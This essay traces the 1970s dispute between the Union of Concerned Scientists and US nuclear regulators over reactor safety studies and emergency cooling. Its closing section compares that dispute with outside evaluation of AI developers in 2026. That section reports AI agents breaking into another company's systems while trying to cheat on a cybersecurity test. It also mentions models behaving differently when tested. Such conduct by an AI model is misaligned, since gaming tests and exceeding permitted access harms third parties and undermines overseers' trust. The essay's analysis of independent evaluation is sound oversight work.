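UCS and the Sierra Club answered in November 1974 with a joint report by Henry Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas. According to Gruss, in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*, they put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the study's estimate. James MacKenzie of UCS said the aerospace industry had already found methods like the study's unreliable for predicting accidents. Kendall and Moglewer also accused the AEC of misusing the study, writing that its limitations and uncertainties "dwindled and vanished" whenever someone summarised it for the public.

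David Inglis, a physicist who worked on the report, said that the people behind the AEC study earned their "bread and butter" from nuclear power. This financial interest is a good reason to check their work, but it doesn't show that they made a mistake.

The factor of 400 can't apply to the chance of a core melt alone, because it would mean about one melt every 42 reactor-years. The NRC's staff later counted 659 reactor-years of experience with water-cooled plants in the United States and abroad. At that rate, about fifteen cores should have melted, but none had. The figure makes more sense if "risk" also covers the number of people harmed, but then the study would have to be badly wrong about both the probability of accidents and their consequences.

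Rasmussen and Kendall both testified on 29 April 1975 before the House Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment, at its *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975). The NRC published the final version of the study in October 1975. Morris Udall, the subcommittee's chairman, later complained that supporters of nuclear power had used the study to help renew the Price-Anderson Act on accident liability.

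UCS then assembled thirteen people to write a 200-page critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). It mainly objected that Rasmussen's team had left out important accidents, underestimated common-cause failures, relied on weak data and understated the uncertainty of its results. These were better arguments than the factor of 400, because UCS could show that the study was unreliable without knowing the true risk.

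### The engineers who resigned

In February 1976 Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from General Electric's nuclear division. They had worked there for a combined fifty-four years. Walker notes that they had families to support and no immediate job prospects. They called nuclear power "a technological monster that threatens all future generations". General Electric replied that it employed hundreds of other nuclear engineers.

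Robert Pollard, an NRC project manager whose plants included Indian Point, resigned at about the same time. He said the agency was letting reactors run with known but unsolved safety problems. He then joined UCS as an engineer with inside knowledge of how the NRC reviewed plants.

Four experienced people had given up good jobs over safety, which is a reason to take their specific complaints seriously, but it is little evidence of how likely an accident was. Ian Forbes, a nuclear engineer who had helped write UCS's first report, changed his mind in the other direction. By 1974 he thought the emergency cooling question had a satisfactory answer, and he became a vocal supporter of nuclear power.

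### Browns Ferry and the 1977 petition

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama on 22 March 1975 showed how a single cause could disable many safety systems. Lewis and colleagues call it the most serious accident at an American commercial water-cooled reactor up to that time. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure-relief valves. The only pump still able to supply water was meant for another purpose and was too small to supply enough in the long run. Workers repaired the valves in time, and the operators shut the reactor down safely.

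In the final version of the study, Rasmussen's team estimated that the fire had a one in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. The team got this figure by assuming that the last four relief valves could have failed at random, when in fact they had stopped working because their shared air tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues point out that, by the same formula, a car that has gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

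In November 1977 UCS petitioned the NRC to shut down reactors until their owners had dealt with two dangers. Tests at Sandia Laboratories, a government research centre, had shown that a fire could spread between electrical cables even when they were as far apart as the NRC's guidance required. Some electrical connectors had also failed in the heat and steam that a loss-of-coolant accident would produce. Either problem could disable several safety systems when operators needed them.

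In April 1978 the NRC refused to order a shutdown but told its staff to pursue the problems. When UCS asked it to reconsider, the NRC refused again, but in 1980 it set binding requirements for showing that electrical safety equipment could survive an accident. UCS therefore got much of the technical work it wanted. As in 1971, its best evidence came from the government's own experiments.

### What the Lewis committee upheld

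At Udall's request, the NRC set up a committee in July 1977 to review the Rasmussen study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California at Santa Barbara, chaired it. The seven members included Frank von Hippel, who had praised UCS's earlier work, and Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's safety research. The committee reported in September 1978. It assessed only the final version of the study, while UCS's 1974 report had criticized the draft.

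| UCS's objection | The Lewis committee's view |
|---|---|
| The study understated its uncertainty | Upheld: the claimed margin, a factor of five, was too small |
| It dealt badly with common-cause failures | Upheld |
| Its data were weak | Largely upheld, though the committee thought data from other industries were the best substitute available |
| Its list of accidents was incomplete | Partly upheld: no list could be complete, and members disagreed about how much this mattered |
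| Officials misused its results | Upheld, especially for the executive summary |
| The method was unreliable | Rejected, though von Hippel doubted that it could show melts to be as rare as the study claimed |
| The risk was over 400 times higher | Not upheld: the committee could not tell whether the estimated chance of a melt was too high or too low |

The committee was harshest about a calculation for control rods. Rasmussen's team wanted to know how often three neighbouring rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the three failed independently, the chance of losing them all was 10⁻¹². If one failure in a hundred disabled all the rods, it was 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

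√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and the team had no good reason to prefer the lower figure. Lewis and colleagues write that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They also criticise NRC staff for defending the calculation long after the staff should have given it up.

This mistake did not make the whole study wrong by a factor of 500. A later estimate for the entire shutdown system, based on operating experience, was only four to five times as high as the study's. Other choices exaggerated the risk. For example, the team arbitrarily added 10 percent of the probability of each size of release to the neighbouring sizes, and gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as they had at Browns Ferry. The committee had no way to weigh all these errors against one another.

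UCS had a reasonable case that the study might underestimate the harm from an accident. Lewis and colleagues thought there could be up to five times as many later cancers as the study estimated, and certainly no more than ten times as many. The study also assumed that people who received large doses of radiation would get good medical care, although nobody had planned how to provide it. With only minimal care, about three times as many would die in the first sixty days.

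Even if each core melt did ten times as much harm, melts would still have to be about forty times as frequent to produce UCS's factor of 400. That would mean one melt every 425 reactor-years. At that rate, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing none in 659 reactor-years, so experience did not rule it out. But UCS needed strong evidence for so large a correction, and the committee did not find any.

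The committee members disagreed most about accidents the study had missed. Some thought these might increase the risk slightly or by a small factor, but not tenfold or more. Von Hippel questioned whether anyone could be so confident about a system as complicated as a nuclear plant. The committee as a whole was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

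It still called the study a "conscientious and honest effort" and the best single account of accident probabilities available. It recommended that the NRC use event trees and fault trees much more, especially to decide which problems to address first. If analysts overestimate the risk of every accident by about the same factor, they can still tell which accidents pose the most risk.

### The partial withdrawal

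On 18 January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary. It agreed that the study had not received adequate peer review, and accepted the committee's conclusion that nobody should use the study's absolute risk figures uncritically. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, told the staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took the committee's criticisms into account. Anyone who asked the NRC for a copy of the study would also get the Lewis report.

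Kendall said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that the claim that reactors were proven safe had "essentially been demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse thought the NRC had not really withdrawn its endorsement, because it planned to use the methods more. Each was partly right but left out what weakened his case. Lewis explained that his committee had not found nuclear power less safe than people thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

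Kendall was more careful later in the programme. He said that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were unsafe, but that this "may not even be true". The Lewis report supports that claim well. Kendall also wanted the NRC to review every operating reactor and shut some of them down, but Lewis said his committee's findings did not justify re-examining them all.

### Three Mile Island

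On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours while the operators believed it had closed.

Emergency cooling started automatically. The operators misread their instruments and thought the system held too much water, so they sharply reduced the flow. The water level fell below the top of the core, and the cladding reacted with steam. Inspections years later showed that about half the core had melted. The containment building held, and Walker concludes that the plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten the health of people nearby.

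This loss-of-coolant accident showed that people could keep a working cooling system from doing its job by misunderstanding what was happening. It did not settle the experts' 1972 argument over whether the cooling systems could handle a large pipe break. No large pipe broke, and the emergency water did not escape through a break before reaching the core, the way it had in the semiscale tests.

The Three Mile Island accident also gave some reason to doubt the study's estimate of one core melt per 17,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one melt in 659 reactor-years was about 4 percent. If the true rate was five times as high, the upper limit of the study's stated margin of error, the chance was about 18 percent. One accident can't establish the true rate, but it is consistent with the Lewis committee's view that the study overstated its precision.

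Rasmussen's team had been more successful at identifying the kinds of accident that mattered. It had not predicted the exact sequence at Three Mile Island, because it had studied only two reactors in detail and neither was made by Babcock & Wilcox, which built the Three Mile Island reactor. But it had named small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a sudden loss of the water supply to the steam generators) as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators were paying enough attention to these risks.

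## What later tests, rules and costs say about the critics' case

On 9 December 1978, less than four months before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers in Idaho ran the long-delayed Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor at half power and opened valves to simulate a complete break in a large inlet pipe. The hottest fuel cladding reached 960°F. Eight seconds after the break, it had cooled to the temperature of the surrounding water, before the emergency pumps and tanks started.

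UCS claimed that emergency cooling would probably fail, that nobody had shown it would work, and that the AEC had suppressed doubts about it. Each claim has to be judged separately, because the AEC could have suppressed doubts about a system that worked.

### Breaking a pipe in a running reactor

*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes six such tests with a nuclear core. The core was five and a half feet long, a little under half the length of a commercial one, and held 1,300 fuel rods, compared with 39,372 at the Zion plant in Illinois. But from the second test onwards, its hottest rods gave off about as much heat per foot as Zion's, or more.

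Five of the tests show the range of results:

| Test | Power | Conditions | Hottest cladding | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2 | 25 MW | Main pumps kept running | 960°F | Missed the early cooling |
| L2-3 | 37 MW | Main pumps kept running | 1,186°F | About 126°F too high, even when redone afterwards |
| L2-5 | 36 MW | Main pumps stopped almost at once | 1,479°F | 1,488°F, predicted beforehand |
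| LP-LB-1 | 49 MW | Main pumps stopped, less emergency water | 1,810°F | About 108°F too low when redone afterwards |
| LP-FP-1 | 37 MW | Emergency water withheld until rods burst | 1,718°F | No fair comparison, because some water leaked in early |

The hottest test, LP-LB-1, stayed 390 degrees below the legal limit of 2,200°F, although it was deliberately harsh. Engineers ran the reactor near British licensing limits and used 70 percent as much water from the pressurised tanks, and half as much from the emergency pumps, as in a test based on American rules. Water still cooled the whole core within 72 seconds.

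Unlike in the semiscale tests, only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break. Modro and colleagues conclude that emergency cooling worked even when engineers weakened it, and that a large pipe break was much less severe for the core than expected.

### The cooling nobody predicted

The early cooling in the first test came from the reactor's ordinary water. For about three and a half seconds, relatively cool water rushed out of the broken pipe. Then hotter water from the core reached the break and began to boil there. Steam takes up far more room than water, so less mass escaped each second. The main pumps were still pushing water into the vessel through the unbroken loop, so for a few seconds more water entered than left. The surplus rose through the core and cooled the rods.

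The computer codes missed this because they overestimated how much water would flow out of the break. In *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0*, Leach and Linebarger (1979) describe how engineers corrected the flow until the code reproduced the first test. When they used the corrected model to predict the second test, it missed the early cooling again.

Even a good prediction could be partly luck. In test L2-5, the code predicted the highest temperature to within nine degrees, but it put the peak much too early and missed a burst of cooling from water falling back into the top of the core. In LP-LB-1, the recalculated peak was too low, so the errors did not always overstate the danger. However, these codes were designed to be realistic and left out most of the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the AEC had required for licensing in 1973.

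Leach and Linebarger argued in 1979 that a commercial reactor would cool early too, and that the licensing rules were therefore more cautious than anyone had thought. Part of their argument was circular. As support, they showed that the corrected code's results for the Zion plant matched LOFT's, but that code had just failed to predict the second LOFT test. Later tests showed that the early cooling usually did not happen if the main pumps stopped as soon as the pipe broke and had no flywheels to keep them turning.

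The thermometers were also a problem, because engineers had attached them to the outside of the rods, where the extra metal could carry heat away and make the cladding look cooler than it was. Laboratories in Germany and Idaho ran separate experiments to check. By 1989 Modro and colleagues were satisfied that the early cooling was real, but thought the thermometers read somewhat low. Researchers had not yet agreed on a correction, so the peaks in the table are probably a little too low.

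A less famous part of test L2-5 looks more worrying. After the emergency system had cooled the core, operators tried to hold the water level just above the fuel, guided by thermometers higher in the vessel. The core began heating up again before 200 seconds, but the thermometers did not show this until about 370 seconds. Three years after operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments, specialists running a planned experiment could still lose track of whether the core had enough water.

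### Full-size vessels in Germany and Japan

The LOFT reactor was still small, so Germany, Japan and the United States spent about $500 million on larger experiments. Germany built a full-size reactor vessel with four cooling loops and injected steam and water where the fuel would have been. Japan built two rigs, each with about 2,000 full-height, electrically heated rods. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) summarizes the results.

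Almost all the emergency water injected next to the broken pipe escaped, as in the semiscale tests, but most of the water injected farther away reached the bottom of the vessel. In a full-size vessel, steam can rush up one side of the gap around the core while water falls down the other side. The narrow gap in a small rig leaves much less room for this.

The German vessel filled to the bottom of the core before the pressure had finished falling, so the AEC was too pessimistic in 1971 when it assumed that all the water injected by then would be lost. Damerell and Simons write that the early arrival of the water removes a possible temperature rise of 180°F. Boiling and steam could lower the water level outside the core by up to three feet, which weakens the force pushing water up through the fuel, but Damerell and Simons estimate that this would add only about 27°F. They call core cooling "adequate"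 for every type of emergency system in the programme.

UCS's best technical argument had been that swollen fuel rods might block the emergency cooling water. In LP-FP-1, eight rods burst before the engineers turned on the emergency water, which cooled the whole core in about 36 seconds. Experimenters in Japan blocked a little over half of the channels' area in two neighbouring full-size fuel bundles, and found that this made no significant difference to temperatures when water was forced up through the core. Both results are reassuring, but neither experiment produced blockage as severe and widespread as Henry Kendall had feared.

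### How the claims about cooling stand

UCS's July 1971 prediction that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" now looks wrong, at least for pressurized-water reactors of the kind these experiments copied. No experiment combined a full-size vessel with nuclear fuel, and the LOFT reactor did not represent General Electric's boiling-water plants or the oldest plants, which had little emergency cooling to test. These gaps leave some doubt, but they do not make failure likely. Emergency cooling did fail at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, and three cores melted, but this happened because an earthquake and tsunami had knocked out the power supplies, not because water missed the core after a pipe break.

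The critics' claim that nobody had shown the systems would work holds up very well. Modro and colleagues, who had no stake in defending UCS, describe the technology for understanding these accidents as "extremely limited" when LOFT began operating, and the codes as too simple for what engineers expected to happen. The first nuclear test then revealed a major effect that the codes had not predicted. The effect was helpful, but the AEC could not have known in 1973 that it would be. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, was right to distrust elaborate calculations that nobody had checked against a large experiment.

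The AEC's regulatory staff also deserves some credit for arguing that its cautious assumptions would more than cover its errors. For large pipe breaks, they mostly seem to have done so. But the staff had not shown enough evidence for this at the time. UCS asked for that evidence, and the government took another five to twenty years to get it.

### The 1988 rule

In September 1988 the NRC amended section 50.46 to use this research. Utilities could keep using the 1973 assumptions, or calculate an accident realistically, estimate the uncertainty, and show a "high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits. The limits, including 2,200°F for the cladding, did not change.

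By then regulators had good reason to call the old assumptions conservative. Rods in the LOFT reactor had returned to efficient boiling within seconds, although Appendix K did not let vendors count on this during blowdown. Much of the emergency water that vendors left out of their calculations would have reached the core, and the extra 20 percent of decay heat they assumed added to the margin. These assumptions restricted how utilities could run their fuel but did not necessarily make the plant safer.

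The NRC's guidance treated 95 percent as a high enough probability. One common way to meet it uses simple statistics. An engineer picks random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat and the flow through the break, runs the code, and repeats this n times. The chance that at least one run lands among the hottest 5 percent of possible results is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 59 runs, P is just over 95 percent. The engineer can then say, with 95 percent confidence, that the hottest of the 59 results is at least as hot as 95 percent of all possible results.

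This is a big improvement on adding up cautious guesses, but it covers only the uncertainties written into the code. If the code leaves out a physical effect, as the early codes left out LOFT's early cooling, more runs will not reveal it. The method therefore depends on the experiments that UCS had wanted before licensing. It also took time to put into practice, and the NRC did not approve Westinghouse's first realistic code for large breaks until 1996.

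### Hydrogen in the cladding

Research on older fuel cast doubt on another part of the 1973 rule, the 17 percent limit on oxidation, which came mainly from tests on fresh cladding. During normal operation, the zirconium cladding slowly corrodes in water and absorbs some of the hydrogen this produces. Utilities began leaving fuel in reactors longer to get more energy from it, so the cladding absorbed more hydrogen.

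In the 2000s, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory found that this hydrogen lets the cladding's load-bearing metal layer take up more oxygen in an accident, so the layer turns brittle sooner. Cladding with a lot of hydrogen can become brittle long before 17 percent of its wall has oxidised. A plant could therefore meet the 1973 limit and still have cladding that might shatter, which the limit was meant to prevent.

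UCS had argued that a calculated temperature below the limit did not prove that the fuel would survive. The hydrogen results are a good example, although UCS did not predict this problem in 1971. The results do not mean that operating reactors are about to fail, because many plants' calculated oxidation is far below 17 percent.

The NRC has been slow to fix the rule. In 2014 it proposed limits that fall as the hydrogen content rises. The staff sent the commissioners a final version in 2016, and it remained with them for years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and issue the final rules within eighteen months, by late November 2026. A change to the cooling rule now has to fit into that larger revision. The order puts heavy weight on faster licensing, which again raises the question of whether the schedule or the evidence will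 determine how quickly the NRC acts.

### What the AEC kept quiet

The claim that the AEC suppressed doubt has become stronger as historians have opened its files. Daniel Ford had already used many of the agency's papers in *The Cult of the Atom* (1982). Ford was hardly neutral, but much of the later evidence comes from the NRC's own historians.

Ford returned to the subject in *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (2022), after Thomas Wellock, one of those historians, published the book *Safe Enough?* in 2021. Ford quotes a draft letter in which the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that without better emergency cooling, future reactors would be "suitable only for rural or remote sites". This is apparently the letter that the commissioners persuaded the committee to withhold in 1966. Samuel Jensch, who chaired the licensing board for Indian Point, later wrote that boards might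 have refused licences for many plants if they had known about such concerns.

Jensch was guessing about decisions nobody made, but he identified the harm well. The AEC withheld the doubts from the public and also from the boards that had to decide whether each plant was safe.

Even so, Ford says that Wellock's book offers no evidence of a criminal conspiracy. He sees hubris and a faith in nuclear power that made officials confident of results they did not yet have. Thomas Murley, a former AEC staff member who later ran reactor regulation at the NRC, told him, "We all believed our own bullshit back then". In a history journal review, *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, Hamblin (2023) similarly finds that the AEC did little to impose safety standards and often yielded to industry preferences.

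This explanation fits the events of 1971 better than deliberate fraud does. Officials who expected the next experiment to prove them right had an easy excuse for keeping a bad result quiet until then. Later tests confirmed much of what they believed about emergency cooling, but that does not excuse hiding the doubts, because the officials hid them before they knew the results.

### Did the critics help coal?

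The most serious charge against the critics is that they made nuclear power more expensive, so utilities burned more coal. *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, published in *The New Atlantis*, quotes a 2017 *New Republic* article that blamed Democrats' "irrational fear of nuclear power" for helping to destroy the environment. It also names the psychologist Steven Pinker as another outspoken defender of nuclear power.

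If coal did replace nuclear power, many people died as a result. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 percent of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. At the estimated death rate, replacing it with coal would kill roughly 170 people a year.

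Reactor accidents are harder to count. The Union of Concerned Scientists has long distrusted calculated probabilities, with some reason. Its report *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000) pointed out that some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at the Callaway plant in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. The historical record that Ford cites is probably fairer to the critics. It shows five damaged cores in about 14,000 reactor-years, or one per 2,800 reactor-years, which is about six times the rate in the AEC's 1974 draft study.

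Suppose each of those accidents killed 45,000 people, the early worst-case estimate that the AEC chose not to publish in 1965. The average would be

45,000 ÷ 2,800 ≈ 16 deaths per reactor per year

That is about a tenth of the deaths from coal, even with assumptions that strongly favour the critics. The comparison leaves out contaminated land, and Ford notes that some 35,000 people still could not go home more than a decade after Fukushima. It also relies on accidents that had not yet happened in 1971. Still, it makes UCS's call to stop issuing operating licences look much more harmful than it did at the time, at least where coal would have supplied the power instead.

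The AEC expected the stricter cooling rule to cut reactors' power by about 5 percent on average. If coal made up the difference, it would cause about nine deaths per reactor each year until owners restored full power. Better evidence about emergency cooling could have avoided some of that loss, which is another reason the AEC should have done the experiments earlier.

It is much less clear that UCS and its allies caused the shift away from nuclear power. The cooling dispute did contribute to closing the first reactor at Indian Point, where meeting the new requirements was nearly impossible. But that was a small, old plant. Construction costs rose for many other reasons:

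- Vendors had sold early plants below cost to create a market. General Electric offered Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million.
- Utilities ordered much bigger reactors before they had experience with the smaller ones, and almost every plant had its own design. Construction times roughly doubled.
- The AEC kept adding requirements for earthquakes, fire, separate cables and quality paperwork, often after building had begun. By 1976 it had required 64 changes at one reactor.

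Intervenors pushed for some of these requirements and delayed some licences. Regulators added other requirements as they discovered problems in designs they had already approved. A regulator that had settled the main safety questions before the boom might have imposed fewer expensive changes during construction, so part of the cost that people blame on the critics came from building reactors before those questions were answered.

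Ford replies that economics stopped nuclear construction, not "academic nitpicking" or protests. He dates the industry's death to the summer of 1974, when interest rates were approaching double digits and utilities stopped ordering plants and cancelled existing contracts. The decline was less sudden than that, since companies kept starting construction until 1978. He also separates economics from safety too sharply, because delays and redesigns cost money, and high interest rates make every delay more expensive. But high interest rates and unfinished designs would have hurt the industry even if UCS had never existed.

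Ford also rejects the charge that the critics ignored climate change. Recalling events fifty years later, he says that air pollution and global warming were among the reasons his group at Harvard began studying nuclear power in 1970, and that he and Kendall later compared its risks with those of fossil fuels. Their main demand in 1971, however, was that the AEC stop licensing plants until it had better evidence, and they did not show that the alternatives would be safer in the meantime.

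UCS has since come to consider the harm from whatever would replace a closed reactor. In 2018 it supported temporary financial help for unprofitable reactors that met high safety standards, because natural gas would probably replace much of their electricity if they closed. It still wanted stronger safety enforcement.

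## What outside researchers can learn about AI developers in 2026

Nobody seems to have proposed UCS's reactor campaign as a model for researchers who study AI developers, so critics have not had a chance to examine the comparison. People in the field use other precedents. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, compares the outside researchers it has let in to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank can't refuse its examiners.

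UCS is a better match in that respect, because it couldn't make anyone cooperate either. But it was challenging a government agency that published much of its research and held public hearings. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are private businesses with far fewer duties to publish research or hold hearings.

### The published record

Ford, Kendall and MacKenzie based their October 1971 critique largely on unclassified AEC reports. AI researchers can use system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, and risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The law now requires some disclosure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, partly to comply with a California law, SB 53.

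AI researchers can also test a released model themselves, an advantage UCS never had. Testing helps answer questions such as whether the model will assist with dangerous requests. It helps much less with learning what happened during training, or with studying models that a developer uses only internally.

For those questions, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish, and a risk report may leave out the measurements behind its conclusions. Oak Ridge had published its fuel-rod measurements, so Kendall could estimate for himself how many rods might block the cooling water.

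METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers had seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A careful reader without this access might have noticed that the argument was weak, but could not have checked whether the missing material fixed it.

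Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

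METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but says they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

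The gap between 1.97 and "not yet" two is small, and Anthropic let METR describe the problem publicly, which is very different from the AEC withholding Brookhaven's accident study. But Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private, as the AEC had about emergency cooling in 1971, and nobody outside Anthropic could have known this without METR.

Myron Cherry got the AEC's internal memos by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law does not cover private companies. A lawsuit can still expose a company's internal documents. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". But researchers can't plan their work around documents a court may eventually release.

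In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that a few trusted reviewers can make up for missing public evidence. She writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make claims standardised enough to verify, so talk of "auditing" is premature.

Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar had objected to the AEC's reliance on computer codes for a similar reason. Cotra's argument seems strong where experts still disagree about what a test result means, because more of them could then join the debate. It matters less for simple factual questions that one honest reviewer can answer, such as whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal models.

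### Testing before release

For several years, developers have let some outsiders test models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that the British and American government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model. These testers received early versions as well as candidates for release. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is publicly funded and does not need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

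UCS would have welcomed such access to a test reactor. But Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model misses too much. A model could do harm inside the company long before it is released. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how well it monitors the model. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

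Apollo's main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

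METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and lists its report under 26 August. That is quick compared with the AEC, which kept the semiscale failure from the public for about three months. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because an incident with an outside victim is much harder to keep quiet than a failed experiment in Idaho.

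Developers had already tried giving wider access when nothing had gone wrong. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. With a few exceptions noted in the report, the redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions. Developers can therefore reveal a good deal about their internal models without withholding most of the evidence, at least on some questions.

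### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

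Anthropic gave METR fairly generous terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague, and it can't veto their findings.

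Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. In the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started in that tier with a review of the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of AI models). Most of the details are in the evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

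| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| What it can examine | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Material needed to check four agreed claims, for particular models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
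| What it can publish | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports with its own conclusions | A report under its own editorial control |
| Main limits on publishing | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for its results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

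Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's September promise. Transluce's announcement supports his argument, describing its access as "not comparable to" employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

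Of Apollo's terms, the rules on talking to staff differ most from what UCS had in 1972. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

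OpenAI has a reasonable motive for this, since an employee's passing remark can be wrong or reveal a secret. But the AEC very likely wouldn't have confirmed Norman Lauben's doubts about the official testimony, or Philip Rittenhouse's list of twenty-eight colleagues with reservations. Both men spoke in a public hearing, so the AEC had no chance to stop them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

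The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is also serious, because Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers should see them. The public will learn only about released models, though Transluce can say what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

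### Why developers keep evidence confidential

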